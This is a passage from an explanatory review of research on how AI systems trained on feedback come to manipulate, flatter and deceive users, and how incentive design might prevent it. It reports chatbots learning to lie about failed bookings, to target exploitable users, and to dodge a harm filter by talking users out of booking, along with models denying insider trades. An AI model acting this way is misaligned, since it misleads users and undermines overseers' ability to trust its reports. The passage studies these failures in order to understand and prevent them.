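These results describe optimal policies. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training finds such policies. They trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The chatbot was mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. The original Llama model also simulated the users, except that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings in one group of scenarios. After each round of conversations, they updated the chatbot with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, a method that learns from individual examples labeled good or bad.

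They built 28 scenarios with about 128,000 opening prompts in total. The chatbot sent only one or two messages per conversation. The scenarios fell into four groups:

- **Therapy:** users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded support for it.
- **Booking:** the chatbot's booking tool failed, but users couldn't see the error.
- **Advice:** users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and rated the chatbot well later if they tried it and enjoyed it.
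- **Politics:** users rewarded agreement with their opinions.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged violence and drug use, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the drawbacks of harmful choices and agreed with extreme opinions. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful.

However, the incentives differ across the four groups. In the booking scenarios, the chatbot earns a thumbs-up because the user comes to believe something false. In the advice scenarios, it earns one because the user does something they might not otherwise have done. Both rewards depend on changing the user. In the therapy and politics scenarios, users already want approval, so the chatbot can earn its reward without changing anyone's mind. Real people who hear only agreement might well become more extreme, but in a one-message conversation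 that would be a side effect.

In a further test, Williams and colleagues made only some of the therapy users exploitable and had the rest reward good advice. Even when 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. This matches the earlier result that personal data can create an incentive to influence people. This targeting also makes the problem harder to find, because this version scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity.

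Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding safety examples improved scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy scenarios, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Before each update, the researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations that looked harmful. This stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

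The experiment doesn't establish how common exploitable feedback is, because the researchers built it into the simulated users, and they call the advice scenarios unrealistic. They didn't test real users, partly for ethical reasons, but they cite a study by Wen and others in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators on factual and coding questions. The experiment also didn't confirm the theory about long horizons. In exploratory runs with up to 10 steps, training was unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much compared with runs of 1 or 2 steps. Williams and colleagues blame their training method, and the prediction remains untested in this setting.

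### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A few months later, something similar happened in a product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

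The update added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. This resembles the clickbait example, where a short horizon leaves out a later harm.

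Before release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. This was poor evidence of safety, because the test relied partly on the same kind of approval that the update had trained the model to win, so any flattery that raised approval would also help the model pass.

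The case is limited evidence about the effect of the ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. To isolate the effect, it would have to train two versions that differed only in whether they used the ratings, and it doesn't report doing so. It also doesn't report measuring whether users' beliefs or behaviour changed.

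### Do people reward flattery?

The mathematics of how feedback could cause sycophancy is fairly simple. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study training that maximises a learned reward r while penalising departures from the original model. Let A be 1 if a response agrees with a user's false claim and 0 if it doesn't, and let β be the strength of optimisation. For any prompt, the optimal policy changes the rate of agreement by

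Cov(A, e^{βr}) / E[e^{βr}],

where the covariance and the expectation are over the original model's responses. Agreement therefore increases exactly when agreeing responses tend to have higher values of e^{βr}. When β is small, this means that they have a higher average reward.

Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, and agreeing always earns 1 more point of reward than correcting the claim. With β = 1, the optimal policy agrees 0.3e/(0.3e + 0.7) = 54% of the time. With β = 2, it agrees 76% of the time. A model that originally agreed only 1% of the time would agree 3% of the time with β = 1. Optimisation can greatly amplify a tendency, but only if the model already has it. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement and that behaviour drifted in every configuration they considered.

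It is less clear whether people's ratings favour flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim needed correction or qualification. The Meta team first used an automated grader to compare preferred and rejected responses in three public datasets of human preferences. The gap between them is the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable than the rejected one, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

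| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

The preference for agreement was modest and often strongest where agreement was appropriate, though this varied a lot between datasets. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where people rate responses on an open website, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited people from five countries to study differences in values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they generally prefer agreement.

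Strong optimisation can make even a small preference for agreement matter. In HH-RLHF, when two responses differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time. Under the standard model of such comparisons, this implies a reward difference of about 0.35. If the same difference applied to false claims, a model that agreed with them 30% of the time would agree 38% of the time with β = 1, and 72% with the stronger optimisation of β = 5. The dataset results are therefore reassuring only if optimisation is weak or the preference for agreement disappears when the user is wrong.

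Bhattacharjee and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison, which the GPT-4o account lacks. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, another small model, against an automated judge whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 steps, emphasising these values had produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. Changing what training rewarded therefore changed the model's behaviour, but not by much. The researchers had selected values that were likely to favour sycophancy, whereas randomly chosen values sometimes increased it and sometimes reduced it.

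Adding a profile of the user just before the user's message had a larger effect, without any further training. Across 14 models, it increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. Earlier training may have caused the models to respond to profiles this way, but a company could reduce the effect by changing the model's input, without changing the reward.

Some of the tendency may also arise before any training on human feedback. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites evidence of sycophancy in base models, which have only learned to predict text, and a failed attempt to reproduce the finding on OpenAI's base models. If the original finding holds, feedback training may mostly amplify a tendency that models pick up from human writing. Removing the reward for agreement would then keep the tendency from growing but wouldn't eliminate it.

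## When is influence intended, and when is it manipulation?

Two chatbots may flatter their users in the same words for different reasons. One learned the pattern from human writing. The other flatters users to make them feel good, because users who feel good give higher ratings. It would stop if they were going to feel good anyway. Both chatbots influence their users, but only the second does so intentionally, in a sense that researchers have tried to define precisely.

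### The test for intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that someone intends an outcome if they would have acted differently had their action not affected it. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the example of a man who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys someone else's car in the fire. He would leave the garage alone if he were sure to get the money anyway, so he intends to collect the money. But he would still start the fire if the car were sure to burn anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it, even if he knew the fire would. Lawyers call intent in this sense direct intent. Indirect intent is broader and also covers side effects that are almost certain, such as the loss of the car.

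For a system that maximises expected utility, the test has four steps:

1. Calculate the expected utility of the action the system chose.
2. Pick an alternative from a reference set of actions it could have taken instead.
3. Calculate what the alternative would earn if the outcome in question stayed as the chosen action would have made it.
4. If the alternative is now at least as good, the system intended to affect that outcome.

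We can try this on the post example, where the recommender shows the political post. The table compares the original numbers with a variant in which clicks depend only on mood. In the variant, agitated users click 90% of the time and calm users 30%.

| Expected clicks | Political post | Apolitical post | Apolitical post, with moods as after the political one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks depend only on mood | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
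| Original example | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.485 |

In the variant, the recommender intends to agitate users, because the apolitical post would earn just as much as the political one if they were going to be agitated anyway. In the original example, the recommender doesn't intend to agitate them, because the apolitical post would still earn only 0.485. Yet the indirect effect behind the instrumental control incentive is 0.30 in both cases. That effect is calculated by changing users' moods while the political post stays in place, whereas the intention test switches the post and leaves the moods as they are.

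The result for the original example seems wrong, because the political post earns more only by agitating people. The test gives this result because the recommender's only alternative changes both the topic and the mood. Suppose the recommender could also show a calmly written political post that agitates only 20% of users. That post would earn 0.42, or 0.72 if users were going to be as agitated as the usual political post makes them. The test would then find that the recommender intends to agitate people. The test can separate two reasons for an action only if some alternative separates them.

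Whether an effect counts as intended can also depend on the alternatives considered, even in simpler cases. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is another job that pays the same and would please his parents, he intends only to impress her. A claim about intent therefore needs to state its reference set of alternatives, just as a claim about influence needs to state its baseline.

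People can also act for several reasons at once. Suppose Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant it to kill Sibella, and vice versa. If we tested the deaths one at a time, neither would count as intended. The definition therefore lets us fix a set of outcomes together, but the set must be minimal, meaning no smaller part of it would be enough. Otherwise we could add any side effect to the set and call it intended.

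### A recommender that keeps people watching

Ward and colleagues apply a refined version of the test to a recommender that scores 1 when a user watches what it shows and 0 otherwise. Half of users prefer comedy and half prefer drama, and the recommender receives each user's preference as input. It can show comedy, drama or addictive content. Users watch the genre they prefer, and they all watch addictive content.

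Suppose a recommender shows everyone addictive content, which earns 1 per user. Always showing comedy would earn 0.5, because drama lovers wouldn't watch. If drama lovers were sure to watch anyway, comedy would earn just as much as the addictive content, so the recommender intends to make drama lovers watch. Comparing the addictive content with always showing drama shows that the recommender also intends to make comedy lovers watch.

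Suppose some users fall asleep with the app running, which is the best possible outcome for the recommender but one it can't cause. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, a system intends an outcome only if no other possible outcome would be better for it, so the only watching the recommender intends is that of sleeping users. Ward and colleagues avoid this result by fixing outcomes only in particular settings of the background factors. A sleeping user would "watch" whatever the recommender did, so the recommender doesn't intend it. Ward and colleagues prove that, under their definition, a system can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision causes that outcome in its own model of the world.

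However, a recommender that matches content to each user's taste also earns 1 and also intends people to watch, so the test can't distinguish serving people's tastes from exploiting a weakness. To tell the two apart, we could add the user's craving to the model. If users were going to crave the app anyway, comedy would do as well as addictive content, so the addictive recommender, unlike the one that matches tastes, intends the craving.

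Intention has the same graph test as an instrumental control incentive, so a path in the graph again shows only that the intention is possible.

### Inferring intention from behaviour

The definition depends on what the system believes. In an old philosophical example, a man driving to his uncle's house to kill him accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted to kill his uncle, but he didn't intend to do it by running over the pedestrian. Researchers can't easily read a trained network's model of the world, so Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test, which guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system then acts differently. They prove that the test agrees with the definition if the system always finds the best policy when its environment changes, and prefers its chosen policy to an alternative only when the chosen policy earns strictly more.

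The behavioural test has been applied to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the goal is to collect a coin. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers placed the coin in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so by this test it had not intended to get the coin. An agent that had trained with coins in many places changed course when the coin was moved.

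They also tried the test on GPT-4, but they print single exchanges and give no success rates. In one case, they told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user's question mentioned a banana, GPT-4 agreed that it was a good choice. When the question mentioned an apple, GPT-4 kept hinting. The apple case makes the test fairly convincing because it shows that GPT-4 wasn't just reacting to any mention of fruit.

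Another test lacks such a control. A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to make the user seek help. They may be right, but the test doesn't show whether other reassuring sentences would have had the same effect.

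In a third test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, this result implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named C-4, in which case it didn't intend to teach the user about explosives. Or it may have known all along, and the mention of C-4 may have changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm, in which case it may have intended to. The transcripts don't show which explanation is right, because telling a model that an outcome is guaranteed can also change what it knows or which goal it pursues.

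Chatbots also choose words partly at random, so two different replies may not show a change of policy. Ward and colleagues count a change only if the meaning differs. It would be more reliable to run each version many times and compare how often each kind of reply appears. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) offers a related tool for working out what a model would have done in another situation, in terms of meaning rather than individual words.

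The behavioural test has a different problem when the recommender is already trained. If we guarantee a click without giving the recommender any sign of this, it will keep showing the same posts, and the test will detect no intention. If we instead retrain it in a world where every user clicks, its policy may change, because every post now gets the same reward. The result therefore depends on whether "the system" includes the training process, as it did for incentives in the Q-learning example.

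### Deception

Philosophers broadly agree that deceiving someone involves intending to give them a belief that one thinks is false. In 2023, Ward and others turned this into a causal definition in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. One agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other to believe a claim that is false and that the first agent doesn't believe.

Belief is also defined by behaviour. An agent believes a claim if it acts as it would after observing that the claim was true, and would have acted differently after observing that the claim was false. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a failed hotel booking went through. If the user packs a bag, as they would after seeing a real confirmation, and would have stayed at home after seeing an error message, they believe the booking exists. If they would pack in either case, perhaps because they plan to sleep at a friend's house, we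 can't infer what they believe from their packing.

A chatbot's later report of what it believed or planned is poor evidence of what it believed or planned at the time. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows why, using a model that is asked to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". If we remove all randomness up to that point, the model is in exactly the same state in every run. If we then ask for the number and allow randomness in the answer, the number may differ between runs. These differences can't come from different secret choices, because the runs were identical until we asked.

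Shkolnikov also argues that a false statement isn't enough to show an intention to deceive. He imagines a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the program trades and then denies it, but the denial is random and wasn't selected for its effect on anyone.

To find out whether a model prefers a lie, a researcher can compare the scores it gives to possible replies before it picks one at random. A model that has made an insider trade can protect its gains by denying it, whereas a model that hasn't made one gains nothing by falsely confessing. A model that lies only when it has made the trade may be lying for gain, or it may tend to deny everything, since a denial is false only if it made the trade.

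A better test varies what the other person knows. If a manager has already seen the trading records, a denial gains little, so a model that lies to mislead the manager should become more willing to confess. This is close to Ward and colleagues' test, because the lie can no longer change the manager's mind. In guessing-game and stock-trading experiments on two families of open-weight models, Shkolnikov found that some deceptive-looking behaviour arose without the supposed mechanism. Other experiments gave direct evidence that what the recipient knew affected the model's preference for a deceptive answer.

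*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) looks for deception without prompting models to deceive. It asks models whether a chain of links connects two items, once with the chain complete and once with a link missing. If a model wrongly says yes to broken chains more often than it wrongly says no to complete ones, the paper infers a deceptive intention to fabricate. It treats the opposite pattern as concealment. A second measure checks whether a model that gets a broken chain wrong then correctly answers an easier question about the missing link.

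These measures can reveal inconsistency, but they are weak evidence of intention. A model might complete chains because it has seen many complete ones, and it might miss a gap in a long problem that it would notice in a short one. Neither measure varies whether the model gains anything by misleading the reader.

Researchers also disagree about what it means if the goal came from people. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, cite tests in which o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models used strategic deception, and conclude that the models developed it as a means to other goals without anyone training them to deceive. Shkolnikov warns that a role in the prompt or examples in the training data may supply a deceptive strategy, so deception in a new situation doesn't show that the model invented it. The strategy's origin matters for predicting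 when models will deceive and for deciding who is responsible. But an outside origin doesn't mean the deception was unintentional, and Shkolnikov's own definition of deceit allows the objective to come from outside the system.

### Manipulation

Manipulation does not always involve deception. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to stop you from boarding a plane and tells you about recent crashes that really happened. The paper defines a system as manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly. It considers four factors (incentive, intent, covertness and harm), but the definition does not require harm.

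Engineers can look for an incentive with a causal graph, or by changing the reward and checking whether the behaviour changes. Outsiders, however, rarely have access to commercial recommenders. In 2023, Carroll, Chan and colleagues knew of no work that applied causal influence diagrams to language models. A language model may also copy manipulative passages from novels, even if its later training never rewarded manipulation.

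Leaving out intent would make the definition too broad, because it would cover a recommender that tries random actions and just once happens to do something covert, harmful and profitable. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) discusses a looser standard than Ward and colleagues' test. Under this looser standard, a system has intent if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. But an AI system may represent the world in concepts very different from ours, so its plan might not look like a plan to change someone's mind, even if that is what it does.

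Assessing harm requires a value judgement, which some researchers avoid by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues object that this definition would include a program that orders maths exercises to help pupils learn, even though the program would be useless if it didn't try to change what pupils know.

### Can a trained network intend anything?

One objection is that words such as "believe" and "intend" don't apply to a language model. Some philosophers hold that a real belief requires an internal structure that represents what the agent believes, such as a sentence in a language of thought. A behavioural test can't show that a model has such a structure. The usual reply is that we can make useful predictions without settling the question. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives the example of a programmer who says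 a model "thinks" they are using one tool when they are using another. Describing the model this way tells the programmer what to change in the prompt.

The same paper explains why this works less well for language models than for people or animals. Changing the context easily changes what a model seems to believe, and a model may take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. So a model might behave deceptively in a test because the prompt reads like a story about a dishonest trader. We would still learn something about how the model behaves under such prompts, but we shouldn't expect it to have the same aim elsewhere.

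Very simple machines can also pass the behavioural test for intention. A thermostat turns off the heating if the room is going to be warm anyway, so by this test it intends to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say it is more appropriate the better we can model a system as a rational agent. This seems reasonable if "intends" is shorthand for how a system adapts. The test alone does not show that the system is conscious or deserves blame.

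### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

Carroll, Chan and colleagues think that influence probably has to be covert to count as manipulation. They argue that a system is persuading people if they know it is influencing them and meaningfully agree to it, and coercing them if they know but don't agree.

The second half of this argument doesn't fit their own paper's definition of coercion, which is limiting someone's acceptable choices to one. Suppose a companion app tells a user that it will be lonely if they log off. The user may know exactly what the app is doing, resent it and stay for another hour out of guilt. They could still leave, so this isn't coercion, but many people would call it manipulation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* is more cautious. It treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, but one that can backfire in some cases.

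If manipulation does require covertness, we need to know what has to be hidden. Users may not know how a recommender chooses posts, how its developers trained it or that it is running at all. Most people don't know how a spelling checker ranks its suggestions, but this hardly makes it manipulative. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective that is hidden from them. This definition excludes a spelling checker whose only aim is correct spelling, but it also excludes the companion app if the user knows that its objective is to keep them online.

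One could try to measure covertness causally by telling some users what the system is doing and seeing how much less it influences them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* takes a similar approach, using changes in people's beliefs to study whether an interface that discloses manipulation during a conversation counteracts its effect. In the post example, suppose a label saying "we chose this post because it may agitate you" reduced the average effect on agitation from 50 points to 20. Then 30 points of the effect depended on users not having that information.

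But the label might also irritate people or make them distrust the site, which would change their mood for other reasons. And a different label, such as "we chose this post because you may click on it", might reduce the effect by only 5 points. An experiment can measure the effect of each label, but it can't determine which of these facts the recommender should have disclosed. That depends on a social norm about what people may reasonably expect a recommender to disclose.

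## Can a system be trained so that it gains nothing by changing people?

Even with warning labels on political posts, a recommender is still rewarded for agitating users, because agitated users click more. Other proposals change the reward so that the system gains less from affecting the user's state of mind.

### Paying for predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues redesign their recommender so that it is rewarded for predicted clicks instead of real ones. Engineers first train a separate model of the user's preferences. The recommender then chooses a post, and its reward is the model's prediction of how likely the user is to click on it. The post may still change the user's opinion, but no path leads from that opinion to the reward. By the graph test, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on predicted clicks but not on the opinion.

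This works only if the model predicts what the original user would click on. A model that takes a user's recent history as an input might learn that people who have just read three angry posts tend to click on a fourth. The recommender could then raise the model's later click predictions by showing angry posts now, so it would again have an incentive to influence the user. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if it were offered individually.

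That removes the effect of earlier posts, but not a post's effect on its own clicks. In the example, the political post agitates users before they decide whether to click. It still gets 0.72 clicks when the posts are offered individually, compared with 0.46 for the apolitical post, so a recommender rewarded by this model would keep showing political posts. To remove this effect too, the model would have to predict how users would respond to the political post if it hadn't affected their mood, and logs of real clicks don't contain those responses.

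The model also goes out of date. If engineers never retrain it, a user who takes up gardening will keep getting posts chosen for their old interests. A frozen model can also produce reward lock-in as a side effect, as when Bob's assistant kept serving the conspiracy theories he liked at the start. If engineers retrain the model on users whom the recommender has already changed, the posts it shows now affect later rewards through those users' opinions.

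### Leaving one path out of the reward

*Path-specific objectives for safer agent incentives*, by Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), gives a more general method. The method divides the world into a robust part, which designers are happy for the system to use, and a delicate part, which the system should not use as a means to an end. In a recommender, the delicate part might include a user's political opinions, and the robust part might include the cost of streaming videos.

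A state is delicate if it is both subtle, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for it, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate action on it can easily do harm. There may be no accepted ranking of political opinions, for example, or designers may not trust themselves to write one down. A reward can also be illegal, as when a trading program would profit from moving a market price, or unenforceable, as when the delicate state is the reward mechanism itself and a tampered mechanism would no longer penalize the tampering.

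The objective takes five steps to build:

1. Draw the causal influence diagram and mark the delicate state, Z.
2. Choose a default action, and assume a policy for the system's later actions.
3. Work out how Z would develop after the default action.
4. Score each possible action by the reward it would earn if Z developed as it would after the default action, while everything else responded to the action actually taken.
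5. Train the system to maximise this score.

The score for an action a is U(π, a, Z(ā)), where ā is the default action and π is the assumed policy. In the post example, treat the user's mood as delicate and the apolitical post as the default. The score is then the nested counterfactual from the first section. With moods held as they would be after an apolitical post, the political post scores 0.42 and the apolitical post 0.46. The apolitical post is now the better choice, so a recommender trained on this score shows apolitical posts. The share of agitated users falls from 70% to 20%, and real clicks fall from 0.72 to 0.46 per user, a loss of 36%.

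The score depends on which moods we hold fixed, and the paper suggests three ways to choose them. The most principled is to simulate how the delicate state would develop under a trustworthy policy. Designers who can't do that can use a rule of thumb for how the state usually develops, or freeze it at its current value, as Everitt and colleagues do with their model of the original user. Whichever method they choose, the fixed values must not depend on the action being scored, or the system will again have an incentive to change people's moods.

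Here is the score with three of the baselines used earlier:

| Moods held as they would be after | Users agitated | Score of political post | Score of apolitical post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apolitical posts | 20% | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| No posts | 30% | 0.48 | 0.465 |
| Human editor's feed | 50% | 0.60 | 0.475 |

The political post scores highest whenever the baseline leaves more than about 27% of users agitated. An empty feed does, so with that baseline the recommender still shows politics to everyone, and 70% of its users still end up agitated. It no longer gains anything by agitating them, because its score doesn't count the effects of the moods it causes. It shows the political post because users who are already agitated like it so much.

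The score can also be hard to estimate from data. For a single step, a randomised experiment can supply the numbers if the background factors are independent, as we assumed for the post example. For more than one step, experiments generally can't identify the score. Suppose today's post leads a user to follow a political page, and following the page affects tomorrow's clicks both directly and through the user's mood. To score the post, we need to know what the user would click if following the page had its direct effect but their mood was what it would have been had they not followed it. We can't observe this, because no real user can both follow the page and not follow it. A simulator can calculate the score because it can replay the same random events with different inputs, but the result is only as accurate as the simulator.

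### A person in the way

A small example in the paper shows how an agent trained this way behaves. The agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route is slow and earns little reward. The short route is quick, but a person is standing on it beside a river, and the agent can push them into the water.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | earns 1, game ends | earns 1, game ends |
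| Take the short way | nothing happens | earns 10, game ends |
| Barge | person falls in, earns 0 | nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges, takes the short way and earns 10. If we instead treat the person's position as delicate and hold it at "on the path", the short way earns nothing in this calculation, so the agent goes the long way and earns 1.

In a world this simple, designers could penalize the agent for barging. A penalty of 11 would reduce the value of the ordinary agent's plan to −1. The path-specific agent avoids barging without a penalty. That is the purpose of the method, because nobody knows how to write a full list of penalties for changing someone's politics.

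The researchers also tested a clumsy version of the agent, which acts at random 10% of the time. When it accidentally knocks the person into the river, it takes the short way and collects a reward of 10, because it still responds to where the person is. Its average reward is 1.43, or 0.9 after the fine. The paper counts this flexibility as an advantage, since an agent should usually respond to the actual state of the world.

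This is less clearly an advantage with people. When a user is agitated, a political post gets 0.9 clicks and an apolitical one gets 0.5. If designers hold moods fixed at their current values in the objective, the recommender will show this user politics even if its own earlier post caused the agitation. The objective removes the system's reason to agitate users, but doesn't give it a reason to calm those who are already agitated.

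### Side effects and stability

A system that is indifferent to a person's opinions can still change them. Carey and colleagues explain in their tutorial that a path-specific objective only keeps the system from trying to change them. This is enough only if the system's unintended effects do little harm.

Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability. They compare a stable but manipulable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but stays shut if you fumble with it or use it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because most people can think critically while other people pull them in many directions.

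Their own simulation is not stable. It uses a design by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, with 20 environments, 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, a neural network picks articles for ten users and receives a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click become more loyal and return more often. Whether or not they click, users become slightly more interested in the kind of article they were shown. Each network learns from its results, and every ten steps the program replaces the worst-performing networks with copies of the best.

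Without changes, this process favours networks that build up a loyal audience with predictable tastes. The researchers treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust, because they thought a site may fairly earn loyalty through good service. They then changed the score that decides which networks get copied, in three ways. The first version used users' initial preferences, the second used the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations, and the third assumed that each user's favourite type of article became slightly more attractive at every step.

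Over 100 runs of 2,000 steps, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences, and the version with random recommendations did marginally better than the others. Accuracy didn't fall meaningfully, loyalty changed about as fast as before, and training took less than 15% longer. So in this setting the method removed part of the influence with almost no downside.

The rest of the drift remained. Even a recommender that chose at random shifted preferences somewhat, because users grew fonder of whatever they saw. An accurate recommender shifts them faster, because it shows people the same topics again and again. An earlier remedy moved the networks to different groups of users at every step, so that they would gain less from the changes they had caused. Preferences drifted less at first, but the swapping also made the networks more accurate, which eventually made the drift larger.

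The simulation can't tell us whether real people are stable, because its designers assumed that exposure increases interest. But that assumption is plausible, and it was enough for much of the influence to remain after the incentive was removed. The paper says that one bad outcome from ordinary behaviour proves a state is unstable, while stability is a matter of degree and very hard to prove. It also describes a more worrying case, in which the content that most interests people with a certain view also radicalises them, so a recommender designed only to interest them would still radicalise them.

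### Penalising the change itself

Carroll and colleagues (2022) address side effects directly. They forecast how a recommender will change its users' preferences, compare the forecast with changes that seem safe, and lower the recommender's reward when the two differ.

Forecasting preferences is difficult because a log records what users chose, not what they wanted. The researchers connect the two with an assumed choice rule, which gives the probability that someone with certain preferences picks each item from a list. A neural network estimates a user's next preferences from their history. The choice rule turns this estimate into a prediction of the user's next choice, and training adjusts the network until the predicted choices fit the log.

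To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the program has the recommender produce a list for a simulated user, draws a choice from that list and adds both to the user's history. It repeats this for as many steps as needed. If the old recommender has already changed the users, a forecast that starts from today will miss those changes. To account for them, the appendix describes a second network that infers a user's initial preferences from later choices, so the program can replay the user's whole history with a different recommender.

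The researchers tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. The network learned from 7,500 ten-step histories to predict preferences about as well as a benchmark that was given the exact way the users changed. It also worked when the choice rule was somewhat wrong. The method does need some choice rule, because the same clicks could come from many different preferences.

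The penalised recommender's reward is the sum of three equally weighted scores. The first is ordinary engagement, measured by users' preferences at the time. The other two are calculated for the same items using the two earlier baselines: users' initial preferences and their preferences under random recommendations. The results below come from training on the simulated users themselves, and the columns without a penalty repeat the earlier scores for comparison.

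| Engagement judged by | Short-run, no penalty | Long-run, no penalty | Short-run, penalised | Long-run, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Judged by users' earlier preferences, the penalty turned a worthless long-run recommender into a very good one. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a company that depends on engagement probably wouldn't. A company that now uses an unpenalised short-run recommender would lose only about 8% by switching to the penalised long-run one. A penalty doesn't always reduce engagement, since the penalised short-run recommender got more than the unpenalised one.

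The last two rows are weaker evidence than they look, because training maximised these same scores and an improvement mainly shows that the training worked. The simulated users' preferences also stayed closer to where they began and to where random recommendations would have taken them. This result is more informative, though the penalty was designed to produce it too.

Real companies can't look up their users' true preferences, so the researchers also trained recommenders using only the learned model. Tested on the simulated users, the penalised long-run recommender scored 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43, close to the results in the table. But the learned model overestimated how well the harmful, unpenalised long-run recommender in the table served users. It estimated scores of 1.28 by initial preferences and 2.05 by preferences under random recommendations, when the true scores were −0.08 and −1.09.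 The model still ranked the penalised recommender higher, but a company using it to measure how bad its existing system was would have underestimated the harm.

### Does a penalised system really gain nothing?

A system can still gain by influencing people under this penalty. The score based on initial preferences gives it a reason to keep people as they are, which is the same fault that made the agent take the sushi off the belt. The score based on random recommendations allows some change, but it also rewards the recommender for steering people on one particular course. Carroll and colleagues accept that any list of safe changes will be incomplete and that their method will penalise some harmless ones.

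The size of the penalty matters as well. Suppose we reward the recommender in the post example with its real clicks plus the clicks it would get if moods were as they are after an apolitical post. With equal weights, the political post earns 0.72 + 0.42 = 1.14 and the apolitical post earns 0.46 + 0.46 = 0.92, so the recommender still chooses the political post. It would switch only if the hypothetical clicks counted more than 6.5 times as much as the real ones. A path-specific objective avoids this problem because it leaves out the real clicks.

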